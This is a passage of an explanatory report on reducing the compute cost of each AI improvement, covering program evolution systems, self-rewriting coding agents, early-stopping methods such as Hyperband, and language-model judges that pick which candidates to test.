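# Efficient search and reuse of learned knowledge as ways to lower the compute cost of each AI improvement

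## What one improvement costs

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by trial and error. Someone proposes a change to a model, or to the program that trains or runs it, then tests the change and keeps it if it helps. Most changes do not help, and every trial uses compute, which is calculation measured in arithmetic operations, in hours on specialised chips, or in the price of those hours. Two families of methods can lower the compute needed for each improvement. Efficient search means choosing better changes to try and using less compute to try them. Reuse means starting from the results of earlier work, such as a trained model, a working program or a list of ideas that failed, so that developers don't use compute to learn the same things again.

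AI systems now often propose improvements to AI, which has made proposals plentiful. So the compute needed to test each one probably matters more than it did when researchers' time limited the pace.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Most leading AI models are neural networks, which store what they learn in a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Using a trained model is called inference. One answer takes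 little compute, but a popular model produces a great many of them.

The usual measure of progress in pre-training is loss, which is lower the better a language model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness the results of one process, learning to predict a very large body of data. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a change can make a model much more useful without changing its pre-training loss.

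A scaling law relates loss to compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the usual form, which applies when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data:

L ∝ C^(−κ)

Here L is loss, C is training compute and κ (kappa) is a small positive number. If κ is 0.05, for example, and nothing else changes, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again.

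The law describes a given way of training, but training methods change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates, from figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A loss curve alone does not show how much of the fall came from bigger budgets and how much from better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures the effect of methods alone, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

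### One improvement cycle

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent running for two days on the 630 lines of code that train a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. An improvement cycle is one round of this kind of work, and each step uses compute differently.

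Each cycle begins with a language model writing a proposed change, or candidate. The cost depends on how many tokens the model uses (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that vendors charge for), and it varies considerably between search methods. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, or about four dollars. A method that put earlier programs into every prompt produced and tested 26 programs, at roughly 15 cents each, while a method that wrote each program from scratch in a single call produced and tested 95, at roughly 4 cents each.

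The next step is to test the candidate. In AI research, this often means training a model with the change and looking at the result, so most of the compute for a test goes to training. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, using logs that the French laboratory Kyutai gave them from 3,534 training runs behind its speech model Moshi. Training itself took 90% of the compute in those runs, and checking the models along the way took the other 10%. Only 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute, so trimming the many small runs would have saved little.

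Selecting the better candidates takes extra compute because test results are noisy. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 runs in which AI agents tried to reduce the number of steps that a small language model needs to reach a loss of 3.28. The same recipe gives slightly different losses from different random starting points, so a candidate can look better by luck. Agents could screen an idea with one training run, but a record required eight, with an average loss below 3.27859. The stronger agents repeated borderline results from three random starting points before running all eight, while weaker ones gave up on whole families of ideas after a single run. A false success misleads later cycles, and a false failure wastes the compute that went into finding a good idea. Some methods also use a language model to decide which candidates to test fully. *EvoAlloc*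 (2026), one such method, counts the tokens for those decisions as part of the search, together with the tokens for proposing and testing, and any fair account has to do the same.

The last step is to keep the winner and build on it. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison did this in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) with an agent that rewrites its own scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around a language model). In each round, the best version so far reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, then writes a successor, which goes through the same tests. The ranking gave half its weight to test score and a quarter each to low price and speed. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000. On a sample of 50 software repair tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to as high as 53%. Only four of the fifteen new versions beat every earlier one on those tasks, and with 50 tasks a gap of a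 few points can be luck. The total compute for the improvement includes the compute spent on the other eleven.

### The cost formula

The cost per improvement is all the compute that went into proposing and testing, failures included, divided by the gain that survived:

cost per improvement = number of candidates × (proposal cost + test cost) ÷ gain kept

It makes sense to count the gain in equal proportional steps, such as 1%. Cutting an hour from a 100-hour training run then counts the same as cutting six minutes from a 10-hour run, and gains that build on one another stay comparable.

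In an invented example, a developer tries 100 candidate improvements. Each costs $1 to propose and $9 to test, so the search costs $1,000. Four of them work, and each brings a 1% gain, so the cost is $250 per 1%.

Karpathy's agent kept 20 of 700 changes, or about 3%, close to the invented developer's 4%. Those changes gave an 11% speed-up on the larger model, which works out to about 64 experiments for each 1%. The coding agent's rise from 17% to 53% amounts to about 114 compounding steps of 1%, at roughly $61 each. This isn't comparable with the $250, because the $61 is for 1% on a test score and the $250 is for 1% off a training time. The cost per 1% is only useful for comparing ways of improving the same thing.

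The cost per improvement equals the cost of one candidate divided by the average gain per candidate, here $10 ÷ 0.04 = $250. Trying 1,000 candidates instead of 100, at the same rate of success, yields ten times the gain for ten times the money, so the cost per improvement stays the same. There are three ways to lower it.

A developer can lower the cost of each 1% improvement by getting more successes per candidate. If eight of the 100 candidates work instead of four, each 1% costs $125 instead of $250. The developer can also use cheaper tests. If a test costs 90 cents instead of $9, the search costs $190 instead of $1,000, and each 1% costs $47.50. Reusing earlier work may improve any part of the formula. For example, if notes from a previous search rule out half the candidates before testing, but none of the four that work, the developer spends $100 on proposals and $450 on tests, or $137.50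 per 1%.

That last figure holds only if every idea the notes rule out would have failed. If they also rule out two of the four good ideas, the developer pays $550 for two gains, or $275 per 1%, which is worse than having no notes. A cheap test that misses good candidates can likewise raise the cost per improvement, even though it saves money on each trial.

| Invented search with 100 proposals | Total cost | 1% gains kept | Cost per 1% |
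|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | 4 | $250 |
| Twice as many successes | $1,000 | 8 | $125 |
| Tests ten times cheaper | $190 | 4 | $47.50 |
| Earlier notes rule out 50 failures | $550 | 4 | $137.50 |
| Earlier notes rule out 50 candidates, two of them good | $550 | 2 | $275 |
| Tests free | $100 | 4 | $25 |
| Tests ten times cheaper and twice as many successes | $190 | 8 | $23.75 |

Making tests ten times cheaper makes the search only about five times cheaper, because proposals still cost $100. A second tenfold cut would lower the total from $190 to $109, and even free tests would only lower it to $100. The same thing happens wherever two necessary costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues note that in training, when a model needs two processes and only one becomes more efficient, overall progress stalls once the other accounts for most of the cost. Savings in different parts of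 the formula do combine, though, so cheaper tests and twice as many successes together bring the price below what free tests alone could achieve.

### Three quantities that people confuse

"The cost of AI progress" can mean the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, the compute needed to find the next improvement, or the total compute developers use. These amounts can differ by large factors and don't necessarily rise or fall together.

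The compute needed to reach a fixed ability is the compute for one training run by a developer who already knows the recipe, and it falls as algorithmic efficiency rises. Finding the recipe takes additional compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final training runs took 1.49 million chip-hours. Experiments, tuning and failed runs took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the total, even without counting the separate work of generating synthetic training data. A second team with the finished recipe could skip most of those experiments, tuning and failed runs.

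The size of the gap seems to depend on how new the work is. López-Rauhut and colleagues report that total compute for the fairly standard language model inside Moshi was about 6.5 times the compute for its final training. For the main speech model, which had few precedents, the ratio was around 40. Excluding the standard language model, final training took less than 4% of the project's compute, design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

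Total compute also includes inference for users and the work of every other developer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. It also estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's supply for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

The cost of a fixed ability, the cost of the next improvement and total compute can move in different directions. Suppose the invented developer finds a better recipe that halves the compute for any training run. A fixed ability now costs half as much. Tests are also training runs, so the cost of each falls from $9 to $4.50. But the easy ideas are gone, and the next four gains take 300 candidates instead of 100. The search costs $1,650, or $412.50 per 1%, so the next improvement is more expensive than before. The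 developer may also respond to cheaper training by building bigger models, which would raise total compute.

The compute needed for each improvement may rise or fall over time, depending on whether good ideas become scarce faster than the compute needed per trial falls. Cunningham and colleagues include both effects in their model of AI research and don't assume that either is stronger. Even if each improvement comes to need less compute, total compute use can still grow if developers make more improvements. A developer who halves the compute per improvement but makes three times as many improvements uses 50% more compute than before.

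## Proposing better candidates so that fewer need testing

The main way to get more successes per candidate is program evolution. A language model rewrites programs, a computer scores the rewrites, and the model rewrites the good ones again in the next round. Researchers evolved programs long before language models existed, but they had to hand-write the rules for changing the code. A language model has learned from a lot of existing code, so its changes are more likely to make sense.

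### How program evolution works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any version and returns a score. The search then repeats five steps, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

1. An archive stores earlier programs with their scores.
2. The system picks one program as the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
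3. A language model receives these programs and their scores in a prompt, and replies with edits to the parent.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program joins the archive, where it may later become a parent itself.

A search that always picks the best program as the parent tends to get stuck on small variations of it, and one that picks at random wastes calls on poor programs. AlphaEvolve keeps several partly separate populations, so that an unusual program with a middling score can survive and lead to better ones later. Its best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, came from a search algorithm that took 15 successive changes to evolve.

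AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. Because it tests fewer candidates, it can use about 100 compute-hours on each, while FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. When Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse for the same compute. Results also got worse with only a small language model, so part of the drop in samples comes from stronger models, which use more compute per call.

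Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of its data centres. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, by 23%, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The overall gain was much smaller because the kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time. Another search made one version of the attention kernel, which language models use constantly, 32% faster. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though tools used later in the design process independently found the same waste. In an update also titled *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for chip design and reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest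 models.

The compute used by the searches is unknown, so the compute per improvement is hard to estimate from these results. But Google runs the same kernels and scheduling rules all the time, so even a search with thousands of candidates probably saved more compute than it used.

### Better parents, fewer copies and the right model

Thousands of candidates are still too many when each test takes a lot of compute. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tried to reduce the number by changing how the search picks parents, handles near-copies and chooses among language models.

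ShinkaEvolve gives each program in the archive a weight, and the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to it:

weight = σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of children)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for a program with the median score and close to 1 for a much better one, and λ sets how sharply it rises. If the leading program gets 0.9 for its score but has nine children, its weight is 0.9 / (1 + 9) = 0.09. A median program without children has a weight of 0.5, which makes it more than five times as likely as the leading program to be the next parent.

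Language models often propose programs that are nearly identical to earlier ones. Before running a new program, ShinkaEvolve converts its code into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this list with those of the programs already in the population. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program differs in any way that matters, and the search rejects it if it doesn't. This avoids the test, although generating the program has already used tokens.

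ShinkaEvolve chooses which language model writes the next candidate based on the credit each model has received for earlier programs. A model receives credit only when its program beats both the parent and the starting program. The credit is e^x − 1, where x is the size of the improvement, so an improvement of 2 receives 3.7 times as much as an improvement of 1. The search mostly uses the models with the most credit, but it keeps trying the less-used ones in case they have become useful.

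Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on a standard puzzle, placing 26 circles in a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Its sum of about 2.63598 was only 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. But it found this solution within 150 candidates, where earlier systems typically need thousands.

Lange and colleagues then removed the mechanisms one at a time, again on circle packing. Rejecting near-copies helped a great deal. Most of that benefit came from the similarity check alone, and the language model's judgement added little. The weighted choice of parents beat a search that always used the best program, which improved quickly and then stalled. The evidence for adaptive model choice is less clear, because they call its advantage over an even mix of models significant in the text but slight in the graph's caption.

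### How much the search method matters

Some of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency came from its prompt. The default prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests placing circles at the corners and names a suitable optimisation package. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that the system reached the best known result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they suggest that the figure of 150 candidates isn't due to the search alone.

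Gideoni and colleagues also compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling, which has the model write every program from scratch and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sequential sampling, which shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The comparison wasn't quite even, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and split its calls among three Gemini models, while the simple methods used only the strongest of the three. But on ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods won on eight. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets, so no design seems to have a secure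 lead.

How people state the problem can matter more than any of this. On one of the nine problems, a bound in Fourier analysis where lower is better, every method improved the old record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a total gain about twenty times that of search alone. They also point to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. There, a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether the search got stuck.

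Earlier attempts can still be a useful guide. Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on ten machine-learning competitions, giving each method 24 hours to build a good model. Independent sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system on only two of the ten, while sequential sampling did so on six. Independent sampling seems to work well when a strong model can write a good solution in one go, and badly when the solution has to be developed in stages.

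### Several candidates from one call

Showing the model earlier programs makes prompts long, and the model has to process the prompt at every call. This is why the method that did so in the comparison by Xu and colleagues could generate so few candidates within its budget. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asks for several different programs in one reply, so that they share one prompt. If the prompt has c tokens and each program has o tokens, K separate calls use K × (c + o) tokens, while one joint call uses about c + K × o. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and programs of 2,000 tokens, five separate calls use 60,000 tokens and one joint call uses 20,000.

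Yang and colleagues compared TurboEvolve with OpenEvolve, the open-source system they built it on. They used two language models to test both systems on five mathematical problems and three tasks that involved speeding up chip kernels. For the same number of tested programs, TurboEvolve made an average of 73% fewer calls and cost an average of 71% less in model fees. The saving ranged from just under half to 95%. TurboEvolve's final scores were better in 13 of the 16 comparisons.

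Part of the benefit seems to come from the candidates themselves. A model that writes several programs in one reply can make them complement each other, while programs from separate calls are written independently. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on the Fourier problem, using the same prompts and testing about 800 programs from each. The joint calls reached 0.331 on average and the separate calls 0.347, where lower is better.

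But larger sets also mean more tests. In 495 calls on circle packing that each returned seven programs, the first program improved on its parent 9% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 33% of the time. Testing only the first would take about 11 tests per successful call, compared with about 21 for testing all seven. The real difference in compute may be smaller, because some programs fail at once and take little compute to test. Still, large sets make most sense when a call takes much more compute than a test.

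TurboEvolve adjusts the number of candidates per call during the search. Each population starts at five. If three calls in a row add no new entry to the archive, the number rises by two, up to a maximum of seven. If all three add an entry, it falls by two, down to a minimum of one. On circle packing, this search reached a sum of 2.635 after about 212 programs, compared with 369 at a fixed three per call and 567 at a fixed seven. Final scores after 800 programs were nearly the same, so the adjustment saved candidates but did not lead to better solutions. TurboEvolve can also reuse programs from earlier searches as starting points.

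### Agents that rewrite their own code

Program evolution can also modify the scaffold of the agent that does the rewriting. If the agent becomes a better programmer, its later proposals may improve too. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead.

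Their search starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent at random, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer working children. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agent of Robeyns and colleagues, by contrast, always built on its best version so far. The language model's weights never change.

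Over 80 rounds, with one new agent in each, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench gain equals about 92 compounding steps of 1% from 80 candidates, each of which had to be tested on multi-step coding tasks. Robeyns and colleagues got about 114 such steps from 15 candidates. The two runs used different samples of tasks, so comparing them can't establish which method uses less compute, but the comparison gives no sign that the large archive reduces the number of candidates needed.

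Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive, and it did worse. That version always built on the most recent agent, good or bad, so the result shows that a search needs some protection against bad changes. It doesn't show whether an archive works better than going back to the best agent.

An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the tasks but its children solve 30%, while another solves 35% and its children 45%. The second is probably the better parent, perhaps because its changes made the code easier to improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, therefore rates an agent by the results of its clade, meaning all the agents descended from it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) outlines the rule for picking parents, known as Thompson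 sampling. The search keeps a probability distribution over each clade's true success rate, which narrows as results come in. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw as the next parent. This favors agents with strong clades but still gives those with few results a chance of being picked.

This search beat earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot with fewer processor-hours. It needs fewer because each test of a descendant also provides information about its ancestors. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true value of each family could do as well as a Gödel machine. A real search has only estimates, which are weak early on, before most agents have descendants.

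Better parents don't help once the test can no longer tell the candidates apart. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built a successor called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, found that long searches with a fixed test stalled because all the strong agents looked about the same. They also found that evaluating agents, rather than the search, took almost all of the compute.

### When earlier designs don't help

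El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, studied meta-agents, which write and test new agents for tasks such as answering science questions. Earlier work had put every previous design into the prompt, in the hope that the meta-agent would learn from them. El and colleagues compared this with showing only the best designs and with ignoring earlier designs. They used four sets of questions and three runs of each method.

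| What the meta-agent saw | Average score of the chosen agent on new questions |
|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 52.2 |
| Only the best earlier designs | 55.2 |
| No earlier designs | 55.9 |
| *Hand-designed agents, for comparison* | 49.0 |

Showing everything gave the worst results and the longest prompts. Showing only the best designs gave slightly higher scores during the search than showing none, but the advantage disappeared on new questions. With only three runs, the difference between 55.2 and 55.9 is too small to mean much. The gap to 52.2 is larger and is evidence against the assumption that more history leads to better proposals.

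The agents also tended to get the same questions right, especially when the meta-agent was given only the best earlier designs. The agents it designed without access to earlier ones could together answer the largest share of questions. A search that bases new candidates on its best earlier ones may therefore raise their average quality while narrowing the range of designs it tries.

El and colleagues then asked when a search recovers its cost. The agents it found cost more per question than hand-designed ones, so they have to answer enough additional questions correctly to make up for both that and the cost of the search. On two of the four question sets, their cost per correct answer, including the search, fell below that of the hand-designed agents only after more than 15,000 questions. On the other two, it never did. By contrast, Google's kernels run constantly, and each run costs less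 than before.

### From small puzzles to expensive research

The largest reported savings come from puzzles that take little compute to score exactly. The methods may save much less when each test is a training run. TurboEvolve's 71% saving covers model fees but not the compute for tests. If the hypothetical developer from the last section, who pays $1 per proposal and $9 per test, cuts proposal costs by 71%, each 1% gain costs $232 instead of $250.

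Running fewer tests would save far more compute. At 100 compute-hours per test, 2,000 candidates take 200,000 compute-hours and 150 candidates take 15,000. But it's uncertain whether ShinkaEvolve's mechanisms would reduce the number of tests this much outside circle packing, because they need results to learn from. Lange and colleagues tried one problem where each test meant training a small language model, and the compute required limited them to 30 rounds. The search still found a better formula for spreading work among the parts of the model, and the formula kept its advantage in a model about five times larger. This is encouraging, but it was a single search that started from an already good formula. They tested their mechanisms separately only on circle packing, and 30 results give a search little basis for learning which parents or language models work best.

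Another difference is that an agent's score varies from run to run, while the sum of the radii is the same each time it is calculated. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds for competition mathematics, where testing one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10. Every chosen scaffold scored more than ten percentage points lower on new questions than on those used in the search, partly because the search had picked lucky results. On the new questions, all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. After ten repeated tests, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were indistinguishable.

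Long tests also slow the search down, because a program can't become a parent until it has a score. The 15 successive changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result were practical because the tests were short. If each test were a one-week training run, the same chain would take 15 weeks, however many chips the developer had.

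## Spending less compute on each test

Many candidates don't need a full test. A bad change to a training program is often apparent early in the run, so a developer can stop there and use the remaining compute on something better. Researchers worked out how to do this before language models could write candidates. They used it to choose hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as how far the weights move at each step.

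### Stopping weak candidates early

The basic method, successive halving, gives every candidate a short run, drops the worse half, gives the survivors a longer run, and repeats until one is left. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for a simpler statistical problem, and Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) applied it to hyperparameters in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*.

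Developers can also drop more than half of the candidates at a time. Suppose there are 64 candidates and a full test takes 64 units of compute. All 64 get 1 unit each, the best 16 get 4 each, the best 4 get 16 each, and the best one gets the full 64. Each round uses 64 units, so the search uses 256. Testing every candidate in full would take 4,096, or 16 times as much. If training runs can continue from where they stopped, the search needs only 208 units.

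This works only if early scores predict late ones. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) shows how long the early tests must be. Two candidates can be compared safely once each one's loss is within half the gap between their final losses from its own final value. If one run will end at a loss of 3.28 and the other at 3.26, each must be within 0.01 of its final loss. So tests must be longer when training settles slowly, and when the candidates' final losses are close, as is likely once a system is good and the remaining gains are small.

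A developer rarely knows in advance how short the first test can be, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different starting lengths. In the example above, it runs four searches. The first starts 64 candidates at 1 unit, the second starts 22 at 4 units, the third starts 8 at 16 units, and the last gives 4 candidates a full test from the start. Together they use 1,000 units, about four times as much as the first search, but they reduce the risk of dropping good candidates because of misleading early scores. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that chose settings more cleverly.

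### EvoAlloc

Successive halving applies the same rule from the first candidate to the last. EvoAlloc, which researchers at KAUST and Sakana AI published in October 2026, has a language model decide how much testing each candidate gets, under a written strategy that changes during the search. It runs inside ShinkaEvolve and changes only the decisions about testing:

1. ShinkaEvolve generates a new program. A language model, the allocator, receives the code changes, the scores of related programs, the best score so far and the remaining budget.
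2. The allocator discards the program or orders a partial or a full test. After a partial test, it either stops or goes on to the full one.
3. The search fully tests a random 30% of the programs that the allocator rejected, to check whether the rejections were right.
4. After every ten new full results, a language model proposes a new version of the strategy, a short text on how selective to be and what to look for.
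5. The old and new strategies both judge the next programs, and the search runs every test that either one calls for. After two disagreements with known results, it keeps the strategy that missed fewer record scores or, if they are equal on that, the one that needed fewer tests.

In one run, the first strategy was little more than general advice to use fewer tests without losing promising programs. The final strategy reserved full tests for programs that had structural changes, solved at least four of the eight problems in the partial test, and came from an improving line of programs.

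The developers tested EvoAlloc on two benchmarks, with five random starting points each. The first, circle packing, has no partial test. The second is designing scaffolds for a small language model that attempts 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A full test runs all 30 problems three times, while a partial test runs eight problems once, less than a tenth of the work. The table shows how many full tests and tokens each search needed to match ShinkaEvolve's final average score, and to reach 95% of its improvement.

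| Target | ShinkaEvolve | EvoAlloc | Tests saved | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, final score | 69 tests, 89.8m tokens | 28 tests, 35.3m tokens | 59% | 61% |
| AIME, 95% of the gain | 51 tests, 63.6m tokens | 26 tests, 32.7m tokens | 49% | 49% |
| Circles, final score | 148 tests, 6.1m tokens | 26 tests, 0.7m tokens | 82% | 89% |
| Circles, 95% of the gain | 70 tests, 2.0m tokens | 24 tests, 0.6m tokens | 66% | 70% |

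The headline savings in *EvoAlloc*, 59 to 82% fewer full tests and 61 to 89% fewer tokens, are for matching ShinkaEvolve's final score. They are large partly because ShinkaEvolve had almost stopped improving by then. On circle packing, it used more than half of its tests for the last 5% of its gain.

A developer also saves compute only by stopping the search once it reaches the target. When both searches ran until they had used the same number of full tests, EvoAlloc used more tokens than ShinkaEvolve (129 million against 98 million on AIME) because it generated many more programs. But its average scores were higher, at 39.6% against 35.3% on AIME and 2.547 against 2.343 on circle packing.

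With only five runs each, these leads are uncertain. EvoAlloc's lead on AIME is smaller than the standard deviation of its scores, which was 6.8 points. On circle packing, a control that discarded half of the programs at random reached 2.404, which is 0.06 more than ShinkaEvolve. Random discards can't improve the choice of programs, so that advantage was probably luck, and EvoAlloc's advantage of 0.20 is only about three times as large. All of the circle packing scores are also well below the 2.636 that Lange and colleagues reached with ShinkaEvolve and proprietary language models, so it's unclear whether the savings would be as large with better proposals.

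The figures leave out the tokens used by the 50 candidates in earlier ShinkaEvolve runs whose records produced the first strategy. On AIME, a candidate used about 1.3 million tokens on average, so 50 would use about 66 million, more than the roughly 54 million that EvoAlloc saved in reaching the final score. Counting those tokens, the method would produce a net saving on AIME only in the second search. On circle packing, where tests use few tokens, it would do so in the first.

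The random tests also show how often the allocator wrongly rejects a program. On circle packing, the search tested 296 rejected programs, and 22 of them beat the best score so far. Since the search tests only 30% of rejected programs, it probably missed more than two record scores for each one that the random tests recovered. Revising the strategy may not fix this, because two disagreements are too few to catch a mistake that occurs in about 7% of rejections. Across both benchmarks, the search adopted all 21 of its new strategies because they needed fewer tests, not because they missed fewer records.

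### Judging candidates without running them

EvoAlloc considers one candidate at a time. A search can instead generate a batch and test only the most promising candidate. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a research agent wrote 15 candidates at each step. A language model then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, based on their plans and code and the results of earlier solutions. The agent ran only the winner.

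They tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one H200 chip per task and ten runs of each. On a scale where 1 equals the best published result, the unguided agent averaged 0.684 and the guided agent averaged 0.711. The guided agent reached 0.684 after about 15 hours instead of 24. A second version ran five-minute pilot experiments before choosing and scored 0.729. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best scored 0.748, without counting the extra compute. The improvement is fairly uncertain. A guided run beat an unguided one on a random task about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%.

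Single language models judging 1,000 pairs of earlier solutions picked the better one only 65 to 67% of the time. Five-minute pilots raised this to 78.5%, and four-hour pilots to 84%. Foster and colleagues had removed near-ties from the pairs, so accuracy on close candidates is probably lower. But even a weak judge helps when there are many candidates. The winner of a tournament of 15 has to win about four comparisons, so a judge that is right 67% of the time picks the best candidate with a probability of 0.67⁴, or about 20%, compared with 7% for a random choice. With a judge that is right 78.5% of the time, the probability rises to about 38%.

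The pilots also show when short tests mislead. Agents saved time by cutting training short or using part of the data. Pilots on the full data gave better predictions than pilots on a sample. Agents made much worse choices when they removed the learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of the training steps over time, because many candidates depended on that schedule.

A batch of 15 proposals is more worthwhile when each test costs more. For the invented developer who pays $1 per proposal and $9 per test, 15 proposals and one test cost $24, compared with $10 for one proposal and one test, so the chosen candidate has to succeed 2.4 times as often as a random one. If a test cost $900, the costs would be $915 and $901, and a 2% higher success rate would be enough. EvoAlloc's developers tried the tournament on their own benchmarks, where tests take little compute. To reach ShinkaEvolve's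 final score on circle packing, the tournament needed fewer than half as many full tests but nearly seven times as many tokens.

A judge can also keep a search from standing still during long tests. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, worked with coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, where a test on 50 programming tasks cost $6 and took 2.6 processor-hours. Their judge compares the code of a new agent with that of up to ten strong earlier ones. Ten comparisons cost 44 cents and take under three minutes of processor time. The search combines the results in a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ so that

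probability that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent of strength 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with an agent of strength 1. The search uses the resulting ranking to choose parents and which agents to test first, so an agent can have children before its own test finishes.

This search raised an agent's success rate on Polyglot from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three repeats ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues had reached 30.7% with 80 new agents, while this search made at most 30 agents. Without the judge, one run reached 29.8%. Most of the speedup came from testing and rewriting at the same time, and less came from the judge. The judge in the best runs was a stronger model than the one inside the agents, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's greater knowledge.

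The judge ranks much more accurately when it reads the complete files than when it reads only the successive code changes. Fu and colleagues measured how well its ranking matched the order of the actual test scores, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The match rose from 0.40 with only the changes to 0.68 with the complete files, while the price of a comparison rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 cents.

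Some tests need people as well as compute, for example when an advertiser has to show a new advertisement to customers. For such cases, *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) does even more work between tests. A language model writes several edits of a prompt, generates an advertisement from each, and then edits the prompt that gave the most promising one. The search tests a single advertisement only after several rounds of this. With ten edits per round and five rounds, it would generate 50 advertisements for each test.

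Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that picking the best-looking of many edits also favours the edits the judge is unsure about. For a large number of edits N, the winner is roughly the one with the highest value of

μ + q × σ

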